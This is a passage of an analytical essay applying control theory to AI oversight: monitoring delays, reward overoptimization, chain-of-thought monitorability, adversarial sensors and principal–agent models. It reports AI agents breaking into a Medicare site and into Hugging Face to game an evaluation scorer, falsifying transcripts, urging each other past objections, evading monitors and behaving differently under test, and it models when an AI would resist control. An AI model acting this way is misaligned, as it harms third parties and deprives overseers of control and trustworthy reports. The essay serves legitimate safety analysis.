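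The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had a growth rate of up to 6 per second, about the same as a foot-long stick. Its bending fuselage and its computers limited useful control to frequencies below about 40 radians per second. Several design teams used advanced software to look for a controller that met the usual military safety margins, and all failed. Stein shows with a few lines of arithmetic that no controller could have met them, because even the best possible one would amplify some disturbances about 1.75 times. His rule of thumb is that the range of usable frequencies should be at least ten times the growth rate. After the authorities relaxed the requirements, the aircraft made 374 test flights without an accident.

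### What an overseer can push with

Nobody has an equation for how an AI's values change, so an overseer cannot simply put numbers into these formulas. Bode's integral applies least well to AI, because it concerns linear systems and nobody has shown that training an AI obeys a similar conservation law. It is still a reason to check, after retraining has suppressed one fault, whether other behaviour has become worse, especially behaviour that the usual tests don't cover.

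Force and delay carry over better. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, lists ten layers at which people can act on an AI system, from the power supply of its chips up to government policy. The actuators most relevant to Millidge's loop differ greatly in speed and reach:

| Actuator | Time to take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Days to months | May not change behaviour in situations the training didn't cover |
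| Editing the model's internals | Almost none, once someone has found the right edit | A strong edit can damage other abilities |
| Restricting tools | Seconds to minutes | Leaves the model's values as they were |
| Stopping the AI | Seconds, on machines the owner controls | Doesn't reach copies on other machines |

None of these actuators can undo what the AI has already done outside its owner's computers. An off switch can stop the machine it is wired to, but it can't retrieve a stolen file or stop a copy running somewhere else. For an overseer with an off switch, the recoverable region therefore ends roughly where the AI's effects begin to spread on their own.

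The relevant delay runs from a harmful act to its correction, including the time it takes to notice the act, decide what to do and do it. A fast actuator makes little difference if noticing the act takes weeks.

### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to the documents behind ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public files.

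OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an Australian government inbox for public tips. Staff there saw the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days |
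| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone reading it | About 36 hours |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The government had not noticed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes his complaint that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government.

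The known damage was small and didn't grow by itself, so an 83-day delay did not lead to disaster. But the security hole stayed open to anyone else who found it. A harm that doubled every week would have grown about 3,700-fold in the same time.

Eighty-three days is not necessarily the best that overseers can do. OpenAI found the breach by searching old records, and an automatic monitor might have caught it within seconds. But more than a third of the delay came after the company knew. A better monitor would not have shortened that part of the loop, which includes deciding whom to tell and how.

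### When a pause cures the delay

Millidge's plan to pause the AI after each round deals well with the problem of delay. The error doesn't grow during a pause, so a test can take a month. Similarly, a person could balance even a 10 cm pole if they could freeze it every tenth of a second and study it for as long as they liked.

Whether overseers can correct an error then depends on how much it grows between pauses. Suppose an error in an AI's values starts at 1 on some scale and doubles with every round of self-improvement, and retraining can correct errors up to 16. Overseers who test after every round find an error of 2 and correct it easily, but if they test only after every fifth round, they find an error of 32, which is too large for retraining to correct however long they pause.

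The pause also has to stop everything that can make the error worse. Stopping a model in training doesn't affect earlier versions that customers are using, software it has already written, or rival companies' models. A pause between rounds also gives no protection during a round. OpenAI found the Medicare breach among evaluation and training runs, when Millidge's loop would be waiting for its next test. Other OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face after escaping a test environment. If models act on the outside world while developers train or test them, overseers need to be able to interrupt them within minutes, as well as pause them between rounds.

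Millidge's fallback, rounds slow enough for people to take part without a pause, looks less reassuring given the Medicare dates. In 83 days, or nearly three monthly rounds, an error that doubled each month would grow almost sevenfold before anyone outside the company heard of it.

The AI must also accept the pause, which Millidge expects a mostly aligned AI to do. Its owners must be willing to lose time while competitors carry on. AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, but they did so after things had gone wrong. Millidge's loop requires a pause after every round, including the many that seem to have gone well.

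Overseers can also pause an AI briefly before each risky action, such as sending a command to somebody else's server. People are too slow to check millions of such actions, but a weaker AI has an advantage here because small models usually run faster and more cheaply than large ones. A controller that is weak in Millidge's sense can therefore still be fast. Such a checker would have had time to block the agent's request to the Medicare site, but it would also have had to recognise that the request, made during ordinary research into medical spending, was a break-in.

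## Check that the overseer can measure what it is meant to control

A fast checker is no use if it can't distinguish a break-in from ordinary research. A thermostat doesn't have this problem because temperature has a unit, a cheap thermometer can measure it, and anyone can check the thermometer in melting ice, where it should show 0 °C.

Developers have no unit for measuring an AI's goals, and no model with exactly the right values to calibrate against, as a thermometer can be calibrated against melting ice. Instead, they mostly count how often a model helps with a harmful request, breaks a rule in a simulated office or gives a wrong answer to a question whose answer is known. These counts reflect more than the model's values. For example, a wrong answer may be a lie or a mistake, and a tester can't tell which without knowing whether the model had worked out the right one.

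Researchers can best check a model's explanation of its answer when they plant the cause of that answer themselves. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they knew the cause and could check whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). This measures one kind of honesty, though people still dispute what the results mean. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never names it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

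### The missing instrument

Millidge also published *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* on the forum LessWrong. One reader there objected that if researchers could measure how far a model is from the target, they would not need control theory, because ordinary training could use that measurement directly.

The reader thinks developers have neither the instrument nor a clear target. Any imperfect instrument would also be subject to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Feedback can't fix this, because a controller can't work better than its feedback allows.

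Millidge's post gives a partial answer. He wants to keep the AI inside an "aligned region", which is easier to define than a point. A household can set a thermostat to allow anything from 19.5 to 20.5 °C without agreeing on the perfect temperature, and people who disagree about the ideal AI may still agree that it shouldn't break into a government website. Millidge also wants to combine evaluations, interpretability and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) so that together these sensors cover as many independent kinds of drift as possible.

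AI companies now have some of this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation, similar to Millidge's test between rounds, that can block a model before the company uses it internally. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

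So partial sensors exist, and at least one company acts on them. But a count of flags doesn't measure how far the system is from the target, and it misses any fault the monitor doesn't recognise. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Evaluations have the further problem that models sometimes notice they are being tested.

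Chin and colleagues list delay and distortion among the ways sensing can fail. The Medicare breach was a case of delay. Distortion can be harder to notice because a distorted sensor still gives a reading. Training can also make the distortion worse.

### How optimizing a proxy goes wrong

In RLHF, people usually judge only some of the answers that a model gives in training. They compare these answers in pairs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for what people want.

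Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model optimizes such a proxy too hard. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its score as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against these proxies. They compared the proxy's score with the true one throughout the optimization.

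They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was "best-of-n", in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. The curves had these shapes:

best-of-n: true score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the true score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly its curve then bends down.

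For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to work out. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

| Answers the proxy chooses from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The answer that the proxy scores highest out of 24 million is no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

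Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus an unrelated error that varies just as much. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point better in truth:

expected true gain = proxy gain × (variance of truth) / (variance of truth + variance of error)

A higher proxy score still means a better answer, although only half the apparent gain is real. The true score can fall only if the errors behave differently at the extremes. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers tend to be better, which is true of most answers it has seen but not of one that is forty pages long. The simulated humanoids that stood still to collect a bonus exploited a similar weakness in their reward.

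Training a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues also found encouraging results for weak overseers. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the true score. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the same proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion did. Its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. This goes against the intuition that a stronger model will always find more flaws in its judge. But both models are small by today's standards, and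 a fivefold difference in size is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

More data from the same overseer helps less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In theory and in their tests, the best achievable gain grew roughly as

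√(min(log M, K))

where K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slowdown. The formula also limits how hard to push, because once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm.

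The researchers could see the peak in these experiments because they had the true score. A developer can approximate that score by asking people to compare the newest answers and retraining the proxy on their judgments, which turns a fixed measure into a feedback loop. This works as long as people can tell which of the new answers is better.

The LessWrong reader was right that Goodhart's law applies to feedback control, but the harm depends on how hard developers optimize the measure. A test that would fail if developers trained against it for months might still be good enough to decide, once per round, whether to continue. If developers produce ten retrained versions and keep the one with the best result, they optimize against the test about as hard as in the second row of the table, where the true score is still rising. They lose this advantage if they also use the test in training.

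### Is checking easier than doing?

A weak overseer may not need to match a strong AI if checking work takes less ability than producing it, as it does for some problems. Most people would have to try many possibilities to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but they could check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication.

Formal proofs are a much stronger example. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It can check a proof that it could never have found, however clever the author. Tests work similarly for software. For example, a computer can run a sorting program on a thousand lists and check whether each comes out in order.

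In both cases, somebody has to choose the right thing to check. A valid proof of the wrong theorem still passes a proof checker, and a program that fails only on inputs nobody tried still passes its tests. A weak overseer can safely delegate the checking to a machine, but it can't safely delegate the decision about what counts as success.

The advantage shrinks or disappears when there is no fixed rule for judging the answer. To judge a ten-year plan for a power grid, an overseer has to predict how it would turn out, and that takes much of the knowledge that went into writing it. The overseer also has to notice what the plan leaves out. Research judgements are similarly hard to check. If an AI recommends one of three projects, the results may show in two years whether that project was worthwhile, but they won't show what the other two would have achieved.

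Even answers to short factual questions can be hard to mark. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key and had to rely on their own knowledge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, but that model got only 41% right when the same questions were multiple-choice. The judge gave a lower mark, 67%, to a Llama model that got 51% right on the multiple-choice version.

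More capable judges did better. In an analysis that controlled for other factors, scores from Qwen2.5-72B tracked the models' real accuracy about twice as strongly as scores from the 7-billion-parameter version. This suggests that a judge's ability matters a great deal on such questions, presumably because checking a fact mostly means knowing it. Long plans would probably be even harder to judge, but the experiment didn't test them.

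Showing the judge the reasoning behind an answer might help. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) proposes to test this on physics questions at the limit of what models can do, where they make natural mistakes, because errors that researchers plant may not resemble real ones. It cites an earlier evaluation in which reasoning helped a reader predict whether an answer was correct, but the benefit depended substantially on the reader's strength. Weaker overseers, which most need the help, may therefore be less able to use it.

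### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Goel and colleagues were mainly interested in another cause of bad marking, which is that judges favour models that resemble them. To measure resemblance, they compared how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 25% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 3%, so chance agreement is 28%. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.45. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. An older measure counted two different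 wrong answers as agreement.

The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because good models give many of the same correct answers. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, generally stronger for the smaller judges.

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it oversees can be far worse than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a model answers 1,000 ten-option questions and gets 200 wrong. The judge would also get 200 wrong, and it accepts any answer that matches its own. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge is wrong on about 40 of the questions the model got wrong, and it accepts only the four or so where it picks the same wrong option. If the judge gives the same wrong answer on half of the model's 200 mistakes, it accepts 100 of them, although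 it is still right 80% of the time, and training would reward the model for all 100.

This weakens Millidge's plan to use many partial sensors. Five independent monitors that each miss 20% of faults would all miss a given fault only about 0.03% of the time. But if they share a blind spot, they will all miss the faults within it, however many monitors there are.

Models may also increasingly share blind spots. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, but the study did not establish its cause. It used multiple-choice tests of older models, so it can't show whether the leading models of 2026 make equally similar mistakes.

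Developers can at least choose a monitor from another company, although the company that made the model may object. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the British institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full written reasoning of OpenAI's models. The institute had warned that models from one family may share blind spots, and it said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

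### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and institutes called this a unique opportunity, because an overseer can check these steps for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They also warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

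Chain-of-thought monitoring works best when the model needs to write out its reasoning, as a person needs paper for a long calculation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) includes this need in a chain of five conditions that must all hold for the monitoring to work. The need alone isn't enough. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that two small models sometimes followed a hint only when they wrote out their reasoning. So when a monitor misses a hint's influence, it doesn't always mean that the model had settled on its answer before it began to write.

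Researchers measure monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can tell what a model is doing, with three kinds of test, which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains:

- They change something in the model's input, see whether its behaviour changes, and ask a monitor to infer the reason.
- They set problems that have only a few possible routes to a solution, and check whether a monitor can tell which route the model took.
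- They ask questions where the answer has a known property, and have a monitor look for evidence that the model used that property.

The paper applied these methods to DiffusionGemma, a language model that refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one word after another. It was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it wrote less, which generally makes reasoning harder to monitor. So a new design doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor.

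Evidence from the leading models in 2026 is less encouraging. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little control over their written reasoning, and presented this as reassuring. In September, OpenAI said that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) reports that the model's technical documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI based its findings largely on tests that instructed Astra to avoid monitoring, so the findings don't show how often it would do so in normal use. The company concluded that developers need ways to audit models other than reading their reasoning.

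Models can also do more reasoning than before without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by UK AISI, says that Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model the institute tested managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Reasoning that would take such a student up to 40 minutes may therefore leave nothing for a monitor to read.

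OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written steps when they predict text better or have certain changes in design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, though it calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training on a badly specified reward also made written reasoning less useful to monitors.

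Astra's design worries some safety researchers. It uses a looped transformer, which runs its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

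UK AISI's own tests support this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Written reasoning can mislead a monitor. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the difference or say how many records the comparison used. A plausible explanation for an action may have made the monitor less likely to flag it. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal, so an overseer needs to test whether it helps or hurts its own monitor.

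This also affects how to interpret the halved number of flags for Astra. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, there could be fewer flags because the model behaved better or because the monitor had less evidence to work with. OpenAI's other evaluations also found improvements, so better behaviour may well be part of the explanation. To tell whether the monitor has become less effective, developers could plant known faults in each new model's records and count how many it still catches.

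## Ask whether the system will work against its controller

A capable AI could learn how its overseer measures and corrects it, and choose its actions accordingly. A thermostat doesn't face this problem. An open window cools the room, but it doesn't open wider because the heater has come on or because everyone is asleep.

Engineers already face opponents who work against their control systems. In January 2000 an attacker broke into the controllers of a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel with a million litres of sewage. Control theory offers guarantees against such attackers, but each guarantee depends on a known limit to what the attacker can do.

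### A game against an opponent with a budget

Most controllers are designed to keep cost low under typical disturbances, but H-infinity control prepares for the worst ones. As *Competitive Control* (2021) explains, it minimises the largest possible ratio of the controller's cost to the disturbance's energy. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, treat this as a zero-sum game. At each step the controller chooses a correction and its opponent chooses a disturbance. The opponent can spread the disturbances over time in any way, as long as the sum of their squares stays within a fixed limit.

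A small version shows what the controller gains. Suppose that

next error = error − correction + push

and that each step costs the controller error² + correction². The controller sees the error but not the coming push. If the pushes are random and unrelated, the cheapest policy on average is to correct about 62% of the error at each step. An opponent who knows this can push steadily in one direction, so that the uncorrected parts pile up. An H-infinity controller corrects the whole error every time, so each push lasts only one step and its timing makes no difference.

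| Share of the error corrected | Cost per unit of squared push, random pushes | Cost per unit of squared push, worst pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The H-infinity controller performs worse under ordinary conditions but much better against an adversary. In a long game, no controller can guarantee a figure below 2.

However, the guarantee limits only the ratio of the total cost to the sum of the opponent's squared pushes. If the ratio is at most 2 and the opponent's budget limits that sum to 100, the total cost is at most 200. Without knowing the budget, we can't calculate a limit on the cost. The actuator also has to be strong enough. A controller that can correct at most 5 units per step loses to an opponent who pushes by 6, because the error grows by 1 at every step. Even with a strong enough actuator, Mannini and Rawlings find that the usual linear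 H-infinity rule is the best policy only near the set-point, in a region whose size depends on the budget. Further out, the best policy is nonlinear.

### When the opponent controls the sensors

An opponent can also falsify the measurements. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) argue that designers can't assume a limit on the size of a hostile disturbance. They assume that the attacker can make a captured sensor report any value, but can capture only a limited number of sensors.

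Suppose five thermometers in one room read 20, 20, 26, 26 and 26 °C. If at most two of them are wrong, the room must be at 26 °C. If three could be wrong, it might be at either temperature, and the readings can't be used to work out which, however much computation is available.

The same reasoning works for sensors that measure different things, provided the controller knows the equations that connect them. It can recover the system's true state despite q false sensors only if any two different states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors over time. With p sensors in total, q must be less than p/2. An attacker who corrupts at least half the sensors can always make a false state look as plausible as the true one. Tabuada and Shoukry (2019), in *Secure state-estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, call this a fundamental limitation.

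When fewer than half the sensors are false, recovering the system's state is usually possible in theory but can take an impractical amount of computation. Fawzi and colleagues therefore tested a faster method on a simulated system with 20 sensors, where the theoretical limit is nine false ones. The method recovered the state every time with up to five false sensors, even though the false readings were about 20 times as large as the quantities they replaced.

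An overseer could treat its tests and monitors of an AI as the sensors, but it would be hard to count how many had been captured. Tabuada and Shoukry treat the set of captured sensors as fixed because capturing another one takes time, but monitors that share a blind spot can all fail at once. Suppose an overseer has nine monitors, of which five test behaviour, three read written reasoning and one inspects the model's internals. If the AI learns to recognise behavioural tests, it captures five of the nine at once. The overseer would do better to count the three kinds of monitor. The overseer also lacks the equations that would reveal an inconsistent reading.

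In both guarantees, the limit on the opponent comes from outside the mathematics, for example from the strength of a motor or the number of locked doors. Overseers can impose some limits on an AI themselves, such as denying it a network connection. Otherwise they have to estimate what the AI can do, which becomes harder the more its abilities exceed theirs.

### A mother and her baby

In Geoffrey Hinton's example of a mother controlled by her baby, the mother could overpower the baby at any moment. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Hinton used the example at a conference in August 2025 to recommend that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct instead of trying to dominate it. He recommended this because he expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain control. He thinks most caring AIs would not want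 to lose the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

A mother learns little from her baby's cry except that something is wrong. She has to work out whether the baby is hungry, cold or ill, and then help. The cry works because she already wants the baby to be well. Evolution, hormones and her own upbringing gave her that motive before the baby first cried. If she lacked it, crying louder would not create it, and the baby would depend on other adults to step in.

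The example shows that a weak party can direct a strong one that already cares about it, but not how the weak party could make the strong one care, which is the harder part of the problem with AI. An instinct that developers installed in an AI could also be satisfied without serving its purpose, just as contraception lets people have sex without reproducing and diet drinks satisfy a taste for sugar without providing energy.

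The baby doesn't choose the set-point either. A good mother has her baby vaccinated and puts it to bed when it would rather stay up. An AI that treated adults this way might keep them safe and healthy, but it would make their decisions for them. Some people might accept that, but they would not be controlling the AI in the engineering sense.

### States, companies and hired managers

Hinton had made a similar remark before that conference. Bowkis (2025) replied in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* that people have so far guided states and large corporations mostly to human benefit, even though these can do things no individual can, including enormous harm. Bowkis concedes that this has worked only when a few people got a similarly powerful body to reward or punish the dangerous one, as when the European Union passes laws that bind social media companies. He therefore suggests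 setting equally capable AIs against each other.

Economists study a closer match for the overseer's problem in principal–agent theory, where a principal hires an agent who knows more and has different interests. Suppose a shareholder hires a manager whose work she can neither do nor watch. If the manager works hard, which costs him effort worth 10, a project succeeds 80% of the time. If he does very little, it succeeds 50% of the time. She promises a bonus b for success, and he works hard if

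0.8 · b − 10 ≥ 0.5 · b, so b ≥ 33.3

She needs to know only a few numbers about management, and the only measurement useful to her is whether the project succeeded. This is a real case of a less knowledgeable party steering a more knowledgeable one.

It fails if the manager can fake success. Let f be the chance that an idle manager's project looks successful, whether or not it is. The bonus must then satisfy

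b ≥ 10 / (0.8 − f)

| Chance that idle work looks successful | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 79% | 1,000 |
| 80% or more | None |

A more able agent may be better both at doing the work and at faking it. The contract works only as long as honest work is a more reliable way to look successful than faking it.

The manager must also want the money and be unable to simply take it. Companies and states partly meet these conditions because people run them. A director who steals from the company can go to prison. A minister's illegal order has to pass through officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse it, leak it or testify about it later. Auditors, rival companies and courts employ people about as clever as those they check. A corporation's superhuman ability comes from combining many people of ordinary human ability, most of whom would rather not take part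 in a catastrophe. An AI system made of many copies of one model might lack this protection, because whatever persuades one copy may persuade them all.

Contracts also do little to help a principal choose an agent with good intentions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an example by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. Many adults apply to run it for him. He cannot tell from interviews, work trials or references which applicants have his interests at heart and which only appear reasonable during the selection. Cotra compares his position to that of people who train an AI much more capable than themselves by rewarding what looks good to them.

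AI Impacts counters that people have generally not lost power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many of the decisions. A chess program can beat every human player, yet anyone can close it in the middle of a game. But its moves depend only on the board, not on the person at the keyboard, so in this respect it resembles the heated room. The counterargument therefore doesn't extend to AI agents that can study the people and programs overseeing them.

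### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an evaluation of their hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than public models have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
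| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs happen to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in the hacking evaluation start a new message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
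| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team had seen the messages in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were.

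METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI instead names cheating by looking up solutions as a primary driver. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing grade.

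Many of the agents already had a correct answer, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents attacked another company's computers without improving their scores. An AI can therefore work against its controller without understanding it well.

These agents seem to have had no general wish to escape human control. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they carried on. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which matters more for oversight, although every case was small. The 7% can't be compared directly with the one-half limit in the theorem about false sensors, because the theorem counts separate sensors and these transcripts all came from the same kind of log.

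The message board also weakens the hope that separate agents will check each other as officials do. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

METR's figures are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, although METR stated that the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions.

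### When a model recognises a test

The agents in July knew they were taking a test and tried to beat it. A model that recognises a test could also behave well until the test is over. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but if it behaves better, the overseer's measurements will be too favourable. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of ordinary tasks and unrecognised tests, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 2% of tests, the overseer measures a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 7.9%, and if it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 1%. The measured rate falls as the model recognises more tests, even though its conduct in ordinary use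 stays the same.

Tests can still catch a model that doesn't hide its faults. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The company measured a deviation and held back the release, which is roughly the loop Millidge recommends. But a model that oversteps its limits only outside tests is harder to deal with than one that visibly does so in a test, and we can't tell from this decision how many such models the tests would miss.

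### Would a mostly aligned AI help its overseers?

Millidge's plan is to avoid having a hostile AI in the first place. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, he reasons that a mostly aligned AI would accept pauses because it would want to stay aligned. Hinton expects much the same of an AI with a maternal instinct.

This is plausible for small errors. A person who values honesty might ask a friend to point out when she exaggerates, and an AI with good values and a slight bias would have a similar reason to report the bias. But an AI whose values have moved further may see less wrong with them and help less in correcting them. If so, correction works only within a limited region, as it did for the leaning pole, and nobody knows where that region ends.

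The critics who expect an AI with the wrong goals from the start, complying only while it is weak, doubt that the system would ever begin inside that region. A simple calculation shows how a feedback loop could miss such an AI. Let p be the AI's chance of resisting successfully, G what success is worth to it, L what it loses if it fails, and C what complying is worth. It resists if

p · G − (1 − p) · L > C, which means p > (C + L) / (G + L)

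If G = 10 and L = 5, complying might be worth only 1 to an AI with the wrong goals, so it would resist once its chance of success exceeded 6/15, or 40%. Complying might be worth 9.5 to a mostly aligned AI, so it would resist only if its chance of success exceeded about 97%.

| Round of self-improvement | Chance of successful resistance | AI with the wrong goals | Mostly aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
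| 1 | 1% | Complies | Complies |
| 2 | 5% | Complies | Complies |
| 3 | 15% | Complies | Complies |
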